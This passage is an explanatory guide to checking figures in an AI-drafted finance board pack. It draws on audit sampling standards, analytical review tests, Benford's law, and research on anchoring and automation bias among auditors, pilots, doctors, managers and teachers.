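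- **Understatements.** If the AI records an invoice for $850,000 as $850, its chance of selection falls from 85% to less than 0.1%. The larger the understatement, the better it hides.
- **Ratios and other figures without an amount.** A 40% margin, a growth rate or a headcount contains no dollars to sample.

An auditor looking for omissions has to start from a source that would include the missing items. GAO suggests selecting payments made after the year-end to look for unrecorded debts, and entries in a shipping log to look for unrecorded sales. The reviewer of a board pack can do the same by choosing a few loans from the bank's statements and looking for them in the draft.

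Monetary-unit sampling works badly even for the dollar figures in a board pack. The pack may give revenue in total, by product and by region, so adding up its figures would count the same dollars three times. It makes more sense to sample the pack by kind of figure and use monetary-unit sampling on the underlying ledger.

### Random and haphazard picking

Many reviewers scroll through a document and pick figures that seem like a fair spread. Auditors call this haphazard selection, and both main sets of standards allow it in some circumstances. IAASA's text of ISA 530 lists it with random and systematic selection, but says it is not appropriate for statistical sampling. The PCAOB accepts haphazard or random-based selection for testing amounts, but mentions only random-based selection for tests of controls.

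The probabilities above don't apply to a haphazard sample. GAO says that auditors can't calculate such a sample's precision, though they may use it for a rough judgment about areas that are not very significant. Christensen, Elder and Glover, who write about how audit firms sample, divide a sampling application into three stages: setting the sample size, selecting the items and evaluating the results. They call the whole application nonstatistical if any stage departs from statistical theory. So a reviewer who uses the right formula to set a sample size of 40 but picks the figures by eye has a nonstatistical sample. The PCAOB still expects a properly applied nonstatistical sample to be about as large as an efficient statistical one, or larger.

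Under both standards, every item needs a chance of selection. People picking by eye tend to break this rule without noticing, and IAASA warns against skipping items that are hard to locate. Someone checking AI output might do this by choosing only figures that link to their source. Suppose 90 of the 120 figures have links, and four of the six errors are among the 30 without them. If she draws her 40 figures only from those with links, even at random, her chance of finding at least one error falls from 92% to 69%, and she cannot find the four errors among the unlinked figures.

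Taking every third figure from a random starting point is quicker than drawing 40 random numbers, and auditors accept it as systematic selection. It goes wrong if the document has a pattern that repeats at the same interval. In a table with columns for actual, budget and last year, every third figure is in the same column, so a reviewer could check 40 actuals and no budgets. Checking 40 figures in a row is worse, because neighbouring figures often come from the same source. According to IAASA's text, such a block would rarely support conclusions about the rest.

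A random sample can still have an unusually high or low error rate by chance. The AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (2017) explains that auditors call a sample representative if it is free from selection bias, even if its errors don't exactly match those in the population.

These requirements are unlikely to change much soon. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is revising its standards on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures. IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) doesn't list ISA 530 among the three main revisions, but the package includes related amendments that could affect ISA 530's wording. Comments are due by 15 December 2026, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for final standards. The PCAOB has amended its paragraph on nonsampling risk, effective 15 December 2026.

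### When the sample finds an error

One error in a random third of the pack's figures suggests about two more in the rest, so the natural reaction of correcting it and carrying on improves the pack only slightly. ISA 530 requires auditors to investigate the cause of each error and consider what else it may affect.

Suppose the reviewer's random 40 contains two errors. The draft gives receivables of $36.8m instead of $38.6m, and revenue of $96.0m, which the AI took from the six-month column. In the pack, 18 figures come from the same table or depend on it. Six of them were already in her sample, so she traces or recomputes the other 12. This takes at least 36 minutes, but these figures are the most likely to contain more errors. IAASA's text suggests the same approach when errors have something in common, such as a location, product line or period.

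She has checked all 18 figures in that group, so she doesn't need to estimate its errors. The swapped digits in receivables have no obvious cause, and the same mistake could have happened anywhere. Of the 102 figures outside the group, she has sampled 34 and found one error. At that rate, the 102 would contain three errors, so about two probably remain among the 68 she hasn't checked. At 95% confidence, as many as ten could remain.

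ISA 530 allows a checker to treat the receivables error as a one-off and leave it out of the projection only in "extremely rare" circumstances, after further work has shown with a high degree of certainty that the error doesn't affect the remaining items. An AI's assurance that it made the mistake only once falls far short of that. GAO also requires the audit director's approval.

A figure that she can't trace also counts as an error, unless another check supports it. If she replaces an order backlog that has no source with a figure that is easier to find, she removes the kind of invented value that the sample should reveal. She can replace a selected item only when the check doesn't apply to it, for example because the number is a page reference. She should settle such questions before she starts, including whether rounding differences count and whether the same wrong revenue figure in three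 places is one error or three.

When testing amounts, the auditor compares the projected error with the tolerable misstatement. In a PCAOB example, a sample of one-twentieth of the items contains overstatements totaling $3,000, which projects to $60,000 for the whole population. If the projected error is above the tolerable misstatement, the sample gives no reasonable basis for accepting the population. If it is only a little below, the risk that the true error exceeds the tolerable misstatement may still be too high. The auditor can then extend the testing or ask management to investigate and correct the records.

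The reviewer of the board pack has similar choices. She can send the draft back to the preparer with a note on what caused the error, find someone to help trace the remaining 68 figures, or ask for a later deadline. If two errors in a board pack would be embarrassing but harmless, she may reasonably accept the risk. If either could be in the debt ratio, she should check that figure first.

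## Checking size, totals and trends without recomputing

The reviewer of the board pack can trace only 40 of its 120 figures in two hours, but she can check the magnitude of all of them. Suppose her quick tests take 45 minutes, which leaves time to trace 25 figures instead of 40. If the pack's six errors are spread evenly, the 15 figures she no longer traces would contain 0.75 errors on average. The quick tests are worth running if they find more errors than that.

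The examples in this section use a larger invented company, because small errors are easier to see in longer numbers.

| $ million | Second quarter | Same quarter last year |
|---|---|---|
| Retail sales | 198.4 | 192.0 |
| Wholesale sales | 131.7 | 127.5 |
| Online sales | 82.5 | 77.2 |
| Revenue | 412.6 | 396.7 |
| Cost of sales | 247.6 | 238.8 |
| Gross profit | 165.0 | 157.9 |
| Gross margin | 40.0% | 39.8% |

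### Six tests in order

The times below are illustrative and assume that the tables are in a spreadsheet.

The reviewer checks units and signs first, because a mistake there will distort most of the later tests. She spends about five minutes reading the table headings and looking for amounts that are a thousand times too large or small, or that have the wrong sign, such as equipment purchases shown as a cash inflow. For forecasts, ICAEW's checklist also includes looking for debt and other major balances that turn negative without a valid reason. She will usually miss euros labelled as dollars, because the two currencies are close in value.

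Next she adds up the rows and columns of each table herself, which takes about ten minutes for ten tables. In a table of products by region, the row totals and the column totals should add up to the same grand total. They should match exactly apart from rounding, so the check catches small errors such as transposed digits, dropped rows and single figures from the wrong column. The size of the gap is a clue to the cause. A reversed sign leaves a gap of twice the figure, so if equipment purchases of 12.0 appear as an inflow, the sum of the cash flows will differ from the stated total by 24.0.

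Checking the links between statements takes another five minutes. Closing cash should be the same in the cash-flow statement and the balance sheet. Profit less dividends should normally explain the change in retained earnings, and new loans less repayments should explain the change in debt. The debt check catches the balancing entry described earlier, where the AI added a loan to cash but not to debt. Some gaps aren't errors, such as those that exchange rates cause in foreign debt. ICAEW also recommends checking that assets are not over-depreciated. For example, a machine that cost $5m can't have $6m of depreciation against it.

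To compare with the prior period, she divides each figure by last year's figure for the same quarter and looks into any change of more than 10%. This takes about ten minutes and catches missing product lines, year-to-date figures and many figures from the wrong company. She should take last year's figures from the approved pack, not from the AI's draft. If the AI put six-month totals in both columns, revenue would appear to have grown 4%, from 786.2 to 817.6, and the check would miss the error.

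Checking ratios takes five minutes and shows when two figures are inconsistent. If revenue covers six months and cost of sales covers three, the gross margin comes out at 69.7% instead of 40.0%. If both cover six months, the margin looks normal even when they should cover three.

The last test is to make a rough estimate using quantities from records that the AI didn't use. Warehouse records show 1.6 million units shipped, and the average price is about $255, so revenue should be near $408m. Two such estimates take ten minutes. They can catch a whole column taken from the wrong period, because the warehouse's count doesn't depend on which column the AI read. For a forecast, the equivalent check on ICAEW's checklist is whether the company could manufacture as much as the revenue implies.

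### Revenue of 412.6 appears as 421.6

Suppose the AI swaps two digits and reports revenue of $412.6m as $421.6m, an error of 2.2%. The resulting figures would not worry a reviewer. Growth on last year appears as 6.3% instead of 4.0%, which is well within a 10% band. The gross margin rises to 41.3%, and revenue is 3.3% above the estimate from units and prices.

But the three product lines still add up to 412.6, which is 9.0 less than the stated total. That difference suggests transposed digits. Two neighbouring digits a and b are worth 10a + b, and after a swap they are worth 10b + a. The difference is:

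(10b + a) − (10a + b) = 9(b − a)

A swap therefore always leaves a gap that is divisible by nine. Here 9.0 ÷ 9 is 1, so she looks for tens and units digits that differ by one. Of the three product lines and the total, only 421.6 has a pair she could swap back to close the gap. This suggests a swap but doesn't prove it, since about one in nine gaps with other causes is also divisible by nine. She still has to trace the figure before she changes it.

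The trend band is better at catching a year-to-date figure used in place of the quarterly one. Revenue of $817.6m would mean growth of 106%, which nobody should miss. If the AI copies last year's quarter, revenue is $396.7m. That error is 3.9%, larger than the transposition, but it passes because growth comes out at 0.0%. Narrowing the band wouldn't help, because it is centred on last year's figure. She should also look into any large figure that hasn't changed at all.

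### Which tests catch which errors

The table uses a band of 10% for the prior-period test, 3 percentage points for the gross margin and 5% around the driver-based estimate. A dash means the test doesn't catch the error. Only the figures in the first column are wrong.

| Error | Units and signs | Totals | Links | Prior period | Ratios | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of 421.6 (transposed digits) | – | Caught | – | – | – | – |
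| Revenue of 412,600 in a table headed "in millions" | Caught | Caught | – | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Revenue of 817.6 (year to date) | – | Caught | – | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Revenue of 396.7 (last year's quarter) | – | Caught | – | – | – | – |
| Whole income statement from last year's quarter | – | – | Caught | – | – | – |
| Online sales missing, revenue and profit recalculated | – | – | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
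| Equipment purchase shown as an inflow, closing cash recalculated | Caught | – | Caught | Caught | – | – |
| Debt 1.3% too low from a wrong definition, quoted only in the commentary | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Customer rebates of 8.0 not deducted from revenue, profit or receivables | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The totals test is the most effective check for small errors, but it works only on figures that belong to a total. The reviewer should therefore prioritise tracing figures that appear only in a sentence. The links test needs a balance sheet. If the pack contains only an income statement, none of the tests in the table will catch the figure from last year's quarter.

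### Setting the tolerance

A 10% band is customary and may be unrelated to materiality. Suppose a $4m error in revenue could change a director's decision. Ten per cent of last year's revenue is $39.7m, so the band can let through an error nearly ten times as large as the one that matters.

Like an auditor's tolerable misstatement, the tolerance should leave room for errors elsewhere, so the reviewer might allow $3m. But a narrow tolerance works only if her expected value is accurate. She investigates when:

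|true value + error − expected value| > tolerance

With an expected value of 408 and a tolerance of 3, she would investigate the correct revenue of 412.6, which is 4.6 away. She would accept 406.6, which is wrong by 6.0, because the error happens to move revenue towards her estimate. The estimate is too rough for this tolerance, and tightening the tolerance would only make her investigate more correct figures.

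She can judge this by comparing her estimates for past quarters with the final figures. If they are usually within $1m, the test can find a material error. If they are often $10m out, she should keep the wide band, use the test only to find gross errors and rely on totals and tracing for the rest.

More detailed estimates also help. Overstating online sales by 9.0 raises that line's growth from 6.9% to 18.5%, outside a 10% band, but adds little to growth in total revenue. When a ratio is close to a loan agreement's limit, the tolerance is the distance to the limit, and no rough estimate is precise enough, so she has to recompute the ratio.

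### Writing down the expected value first

Although the reviewer compares the headline figures with her estimates last, she should write those estimates down before she opens the draft or reads the preparer's covering email, which may quote the revenue. For each figure, she should note the expected value, the tolerance and the reason, such as "last year plus 4%, no acquisitions".

The reason is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number the estimator has already seen. Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013), in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors’ Application and Performance*, tested its effects on 59 senior auditors from a Big 4 firm. The auditors received a manufacturer's background and three years of audited accounts, and estimated its gross profit for the current year. The company had reported $20.0m, which was $1m too high because management hadn't updated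 its standard costs to match actual costs. An estimate from past trends would have been between $18m and $18.8m.

The researchers randomly chose 31 auditors to see the reported figures before they made their estimates. These auditors expected $19.7m on average, compared with $18.1m among the 28 who had not seen the figures.

Everyone then received the reported figures, five possible causes of the increase and the results of an audit procedure on each. Of the auditors who had estimated first, 54% identified the true cause. Of those who had seen the answer beforehand, 13% did, and 65% chose an explanation that involved no error. Even among the six of them who ranked the decisive procedure as the most relevant, only two drew the right conclusion, compared with 14 of 16 in the other group.

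The experiment may understate the harm of seeing the reported figure before making an estimate, because a manager in the case told every participant to investigate, whatever their own estimate. Auditors who had seen the figure gave estimates that were on average only $0.78m away from it, so with a tolerance of $1m many of them would have found nothing to investigate. But the sample was small, and the auditors didn't know the client as they would in practice. There was also no time limit, and Pike and colleagues suspect that with one, more of the auditors who estimated first would have behaved like those who saw the figure first.

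The bias is an old finding. Kinney and Uecker recommended in 1982 that auditors consider forming expectations without looking at the recorded values. Biggs and Wild (1985), in *An Investigation of Auditor Judgment in Analytical Review*, found that auditors' estimates moved towards unaudited figures, though less so when they had more audited information. Pike and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which instructions, accountability and experience did not remove the bias, so telling a reviewer to keep an open mind is unlikely to help much. Auditors can rarely avoid seeing a client's current figures before forming expectations, but the reviewer of a board pack can usually do so for five or six headline numbers.

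Reviewers need more than an instruction to write down an estimate, because they can satisfy it with a useless one. *How Do Auditors Order Their Tasks* (Mocadlo, 2016) reports an experiment in which 113 auditors had to check sales records for seeded errors and estimate a liability. An estimate based on company-wide totals scored 1, one broken down by claim size scored 2, and one broken down by claim size and country scored 3. A wrong or missing calculation scored 0.

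Among auditors who did the sales records first, cutting the time for both tasks from 25 minutes to 15 reduced the average score for the expectation from 1.94 to 0.94. They still found about two of the three seeded errors. Those who started with the expectation did somewhat worse on both tasks with less time. The auditors chose their own order, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### What audit standards require

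Auditors call these comparisons analytical procedures. The international standard is ISA 520, which the Australian Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) and New Zealand's External Reporting Board, in XRB's *ISA (NZ) 520*, have adopted in national versions. When auditors rely on such a procedure as evidence about an amount, they must:

1. decide whether the procedure suits the risk they are testing
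2. evaluate the reliability of the data behind their expectation, including its source and the controls over its preparation
3. form an expectation and evaluate whether it is precise enough to identify a material misstatement, alone or combined with others
4. set the difference that they will accept without investigating further.

Auditors must also use analytical procedures near the end of an audit to help them form an overall conclusion. These rules don't bind the reviewer of a board pack, but it is useful for her to check, as auditors do, that the data behind an expected figure is reliable. An AI's own table of last year's figures is a poor basis for that expectation.

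The US auditing standard in force, AS 2305, is substantially the text that the PCAOB adopted in 2003, according to the board's *Substantive Analytical Procedures*. Much of it goes back to 1989, according to *Chair Williams’ Statement on Proposal To Replace Standard on Substantive Analytical Procedures*. In June 2024, the PCAOB proposed a replacement that would have barred auditors from basing an expectation on the company's own amount, which the board called "circular auditing", and capped the acceptable difference at tolerable misstatement. In its *Comment Letter* (2024), the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, asked the board to drop that cap.

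The proposal has not become a rule. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's new leaders dropped nearly all of the pending projects. The PCAOB's agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, no longer lists a project on analytical procedures.

The international standard, ISA 520, may soon get a similar cap. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) summarises a draft revision under which auditors could not accept a difference above performance materiality without investigating it. Performance materiality is an amount they set below overall materiality to leave room for errors they haven't found. The final standard, due in late 2027, would apply to periods beginning about 18 months later, so no audit is likely to need it before 2029.

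Under the current ISA 330, auditors who respond to a significant risk by testing only the amounts, and not the controls, can't rely on these comparisons alone. They must also include tests of details, such as tracing individual items.

### First digits and Benford's law

Auditors sometimes look at the first digits of a large set of amounts. In many such sets, the share of amounts that begin with the digit d is close to:

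log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of amounts begin with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. The law tends to hold when amounts range from tens to millions and nobody has assigned or capped them, as in a year of payments to suppliers. It doesn't hold for invoice numbers, or for prices that cluster just below round numbers.

A board pack of 120 figures is too short to check usefully against Benford's law. If the figures followed the law, about 36 would begin with 1, but chance alone would produce anything from 26 to 46 in roughly 95% of packs. Six wrong figures wouldn't stand out against that variation. Many of a pack's figures are also percentages, repeats or totals of other figures, so they may not follow the law even when they are all correct.

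A larger ledger makes a first-digit check better at detecting invented numbers, but not other errors. If 5% of the entries are invented and their first digits are spread evenly from 1 to 9, the share beginning with 1 falls from the 30.1% expected under Benford's law to about 29.2%. An auditor checking that share would need around 9,000 entries for even a 50% chance of distinguishing the drop from random variation.

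Checking first digits against Benford's law doesn't catch the more common AI errors. Swapping two digits, as when 412.6 becomes 421.6, can leave the first digit unchanged, and so does making a figure a thousand times too large. The check also misses a real figure taken from the wrong column, because the figures in that column follow the law as well as the right ones do.

### Consistent figures that are still wrong

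The last row of the table of errors and tests shows a material error that passes every test. The AI builds revenue from invoices and doesn't deduct $8.0m of customer rebates, which is twice the $4m error that could change a director's decision. Revenue, at $420.6m, is $8.0m too high, as are gross profit and receivables. Every total adds up and the balance sheet balances. Growth is 6.0%, the margin is 41.1%, and revenue is 3.1% above the estimate from units and prices, all within their bands.

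Checks on totals, links and most ratios only compare figures within the draft, so they can still pass if the AI applied one wrong assumption throughout. Comparing the draft with last year's figures or warehouse records brings in outside evidence, but this catches an error only if it is larger than the tolerance and the evidence doesn't contain the same mistake. For example, if $255 is the average list price, the reviewer's own estimate ignores the rebates, just as the draft does.

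A figure that matches expectations can even stop people from looking further. Mocadlo recounts the fraud at WorldCom, an American telecommunications company that recorded part of its network costs as assets instead of expenses. This kept the ratio of those costs to revenue in line with earlier years, although the industry was in decline. According to the official report on the fraud, WorldCom's auditor, Andersen, appeared to have been "comforted by the absence of variances" and concluded that no follow-up was needed. An auditor who took the industry's decline into account would have expected the ratio to change and seen its stability as a warning.

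In the rebate example, the reviewer has to open a document that the AI didn't use in its calculation, such as a customer's contract or the bank's record of what the customer paid.

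## Why reviewers miss errors in front of them

A reviewer can open the right document and still accept a wrong figure. The earlier examples used invented detection rates of 50% and 70%, while in experiments, people checking documents and spreadsheets have caught between about 40% and 67% of planted errors. Reviewers miss some errors because they relax when a machine is usually right, but they also miss many errors in other people's work.

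### Complacency and bias

Suppose the draft board pack again gives quarterly revenue as $96.0m, the six-month figure, instead of $50.0m. A reviewer with automation complacency doesn't open the ledger, because the last five packs were right. A reviewer with automation bias opens it and sees $50.0m, but keeps the $96.0m because she assumes the AI included something she doesn't know about.

Much of the research comes from aviation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people operate a PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten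 minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were much worse than the others at noticing missed malfunctions. When monitoring was the only task, people detected them well whether reliability was constant or changing.

Like the people who did worse, a controller at month-end has other work to do at the same time, and the AI's performance looks much the same to her from one pack to the next. But the people in the simulator had to catch each failure as it happened, while she can check a board pack when she gets to it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether she will open the ledger than about which errors she will notice once she does.

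In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the rest had only the instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the researchers had told them the instruments were always right.

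The researchers call these omission errors and commission errors. A reviewer checking a board pack makes an omission error by overlooking a loan because the AI didn't list it, and a commission error by changing a correct figure because the AI flagged it as wrong.

Professionals make these errors too. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), airline pilots who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine, although the other indicators showed no fire. Bias wasn't the only cause, since pilots have good reason to take a fire warning seriously. But some later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared, which is harder to excuse.

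Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. Both affect novices and experts. According to the review, simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and training or instructions don't prevent bias. The review predates language models, so its findings concern older systems such as cockpit aids.

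The clearest way to separate the two is to record what people look at before they accept a wrong answer. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) did this with a simulated life-support system and an automated aid that diagnosed its faults, and they identified three ways people came to follow a wrong diagnosis. The examples here apply these to the board pack.

| What the person does | Board-pack example | What a log of opened files would show |
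|---|---|---|
| Checks only some of the evidence | Accepts $96.0m without opening the ledger | No visit to the ledger |
| Looks without taking it in | Finds $96.0m in the revenue row and ticks it without reading the heading "six months" | A visit to the right page |
| Discounts the evidence | Sees $50.0m for the quarter and trusts the AI's figure | A visit to the right page |

A manager who relies on the log would therefore catch only the first. The second is probably the most common when people trace AI figures, because many wrong figures are real numbers taken from the wrong place.

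### Two studies with language models

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how wrong AI advice affected 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, while the others scored 84.9%.

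The gap probably overstates how much the errors misled the doctors. The comparison group had sound suggestions, and some of the difference may come from the help those gave. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects. The doctors also had no record like a ledger that could settle the question, so automation bias should be a smaller problem for someone tracing a loan balance to a bank statement.

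How often people accept an AI's output doesn't measure how well they check it. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 economics students, in which teaching assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgments about essays and corrected the other 12%. The assistants missed nothing if those 12% were the only errors, but if 20% of the judgments were wrong, they missed at least two-fifths of the errors. Similarly, finance teams that record how many AI figures their reviewers change can't tell from a low number alone whether the AI was accurate or the reviewers were inattentive.

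### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are also worse at finding things they rarely see, with or without AI. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage.

| Share of images with a tool | Share of tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When tools were rare, people gave up on each image sooner and got used to answering "no". When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. This suggests that many were slips by people who had pressed the same key hundreds of times. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) showed that in more complex displays, people missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

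Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same effect among specialists. They slipped mammograms with known results into a breast-screening clinic's normal work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a test where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

Unlike someone searching an image, a reviewer tracing a figure knows which number to look for and where it should be. If the figure is $8.4m in the draft and $4.8m in the bank statement, she should see the difference however rare such errors are. Rarity is more likely to make her miss errors, as it does in image searches, when she scans a page for anything odd or checks the headings, units and footnotes around a number that matches. After 200 correct headings, she may stop reading them.

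### When the AI is right 99% of the time

If 1% of figures are wrong, a reviewer who traces 40 figures per pack comes across a wrong one every two and a half packs on average. If she notices half of those errors, she finds one every five packs, or every 15 months if the packs are quarterly.

Her own experience then encourages over-trust. She doesn't know about the errors she missed, so the error rate she sees is:

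apparent error rate = true error rate × detection rate

A true error rate of 1% looks like 0.5% to the reviewer. In Lijo's model of a one-page brief, a reviewer who thinks the chance of a defect is 2.5% when it is 5% would stop after 5.4 minutes instead of 8.9. She would then find even fewer errors, making the AI seem even more accurate.

Checking less can also be a rational response to a better AI, as in the model by Huang and colleagues. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue in *Attention and complacency* that researchers should call someone complacent only if she checks less than an ideal observer would. Under the ranking rule used earlier, a 1% chance of error still justifies checking the headline margin but not the footnote headcount, so a reviewer who skips both is complacent, while one who skips only the headcount is not.

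A more accurate AI still reduces the number of errors that get past review, even if reviewers miss a larger share of the errors it makes. This table uses the miss rates from the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues only as an illustration, and assumes that the reviewer traces all 1,000 figures at three minutes each.

| AI's error rate | Wrong figures in 1,000 | Missed | Found | Tracing time per error found |
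|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 16 | 84 | 36 minutes |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 7 | About 7 hours |

Even if she missed all ten of the better AI's errors, fewer would go uncaught than with the worse AI. But her review is less reliable. If one of those ten errors is in the debt ratio, she has a 70% chance of catching it, compared with 84% with the worse AI. She also spends about seven hours for each error she finds, which makes it hard for her to stay attentive and for her manager to justify the time.

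### People miss errors in spreadsheets without any AI

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet with planted errors, and working alone they found 63% of the errors. Howe and Simkin (2006) ran a similar test with 228 people, who found 67%. Nobody told the participants in either study that a reliable machine had built the spreadsheet, so over-trust in AI can't explain the missed errors.

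Panko compares spreadsheet inspection to code review, where programmers also miss many faults. Reading formulas is tiring, and a wrong formula usually looks much like a right one. If a forecast's total stops one row short, the reviewer has to work out which rows belong in it before she can see that one is missing.

These detection rates are most relevant to the spreadsheet models behind a board pack, such as the forecast of closing cash. A reviewer probably catches more of the errors in extracted figures, at least when the digits differ, because she only has to compare two numbers. Accountants who know the business may also do better than students. But the students were asked to look for errors in a short spreadsheet that contained several, which is easier than finding one in a large model that is probably correct.

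### Managers reviewing budgets and job descriptions

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a March draft marked as preliminary, reports the experiment closest to reviewing a board pack. The researchers analysed answers from 813 managers in finance and human resources (HR), who each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The finance managers received budget documents and the HR managers job descriptions. According to The State of Brand, a business website, the text of one budget document said that a contract would reduce costs, while the attached spreadsheet showed them rising.

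The researchers randomly told each manager one of three things about who had drafted the documents:

- an AI tool that the manager had used
- an AI employee called ALEX-3, who reported to the manager
- a human employee called Alex, who also reported to the manager

Managers who thought they had used an AI tool caught 41% of the errors, and about 30% of the items they flagged were not errors. The 41% is only a rough guide to how finance managers do, because the draft pools the two professions and doesn't report a separate detection rate for budget documents. On average, the label made no significant difference. The AI-employee and human-employee groups each caught 0.3 percentage points fewer errors than the AI-tool group.

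The main finding concerns the roughly 23% of surveyed managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. These managers caught 37% of the errors when they believed the drafts came from an AI tool. Calling the author an AI employee reduced the share caught by 7.1 points, to about 30%.

This result is less certain than the average one. If 23% of the 813 managers were in the subgroup, each label had only about 60 of them. The change in errors caught was 8.6 points worse in these companies than in the others, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 16. The draft says the researchers registered their outcomes in advance, but not that they planned this split. They also couldn't assign managers to companies at random. They checked whether daily AI use, company size or working in technology could explain the pattern, and none did. The managers in the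 subgroup were also more junior, but the draft doesn't test whether that explains the pattern.

Afterwards, only 76% of the AI-tool group correctly named the author given on the label, so the experiment may understate the effect on people who know where a draft came from.

Later accounts of the study differ slightly:

| Account | Fall in errors caught | Does it say that the fall was in a subgroup? |
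|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | 16% | Yes |
| BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of a May article in Harvard Business Review | 18% | No |
| Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, for MIT | 16%, as "monitoring intensity" | Yes |
| HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, on a version from July 2026 | 16% | Yes |

The 16% is the fall in F1, a score that combines the share of errors a manager catches with the share of her flags that are right, so it isn't strictly a fall in errors caught. F1 fell by 0.069 from 0.44. The share of errors caught fell by 7.1 points from 37%, or about 19%, so BCG's 18% may be closer to that measure. The draft dates the experiment to January 2025, but the experiment's registration, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, gives January 2026.

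When managers in the subgroup thought an AI employee had written the drafts, the share who asked for a second reviewer also rose, by 22 points from 50%. Wiles told HCAMag that these managers were "kicking it down the road". But the experiment rewarded managers who asked after catching fewer than half of the errors, and penalised those who asked after catching more. Since they caught about 30% on average, asking was often the right choice. Their decisions to ask also matched their performance better than those of the subgroup's AI-tool group did, so some of them may have known that they had missed errors.

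For a finance team, the low baseline detection rate matters more than the label. If the reviewer reads a whole pack with six wrong figures, she would catch about 2.2 of them at a 37% detection rate and 1.8 at 30%. The next table applies the measured detection rates to the board pack. In the partial check, she traces 40 of the 120 figures, and the six errors are spread evenly across the pack.

| Detection rate | Errors that escape a check of 40 figures | Errors that escape a check of all 120 |
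|---|---|---|
| 41% (managers reviewing documents) | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 63% (students inspecting a spreadsheet) | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 0 |

The managers were looking for any kind of error, with no list of figures to trace and no ledger to compare them with. Tracing figures to a ledger should catch a wrong loan balance more often than they did, but it might not catch the false claim that the contract saves money.

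### Teachers correcting a wrong grade

In the managers' experiment, someone could miss an error because it was hard to find. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made the error easy to find. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the grade should have been 8, and the rest saw only one, so it should have been 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system, and asked for the right grade.

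They measured how far the teacher's grade was from the correct one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points out.

| Proposed grade | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11, not significant |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers left a larger gap if they thought it came from an AI than if they thought it came from a colleague. The difference was 0.30 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50) after adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as age and subject. The paper's abstract gives this as 22%, which is 0.30 divided by the gap for a colleague's grade. The raw averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%.

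The gap was large even when teachers believed that a colleague, not an AI, had given the harsh grade. Their grades were still 1.38 points from the correct one on average, although the marked answers made the correct grade obvious. People therefore seem to be drawn towards a proposed number whoever proposed it. In the experiment by Pike and colleagues, the reported profit similarly influenced the auditors' estimates. Teachers may also have given partial credit on purpose, which this measure counts as an error.

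The paper's explanation is that teachers let the harsh grade stand because they thought the AI was competent. This is the weakest part of the paper, since the teachers answered questions about competence only after grading. They also rated a human grader as more able than the AI for both harsh and lenient grades, which fits poorly with that explanation.

The AI label had a clear effect on harsh grades among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, and almost none among their counterparts. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so it is too early to assume that younger analysts defer more to AI than older ones.

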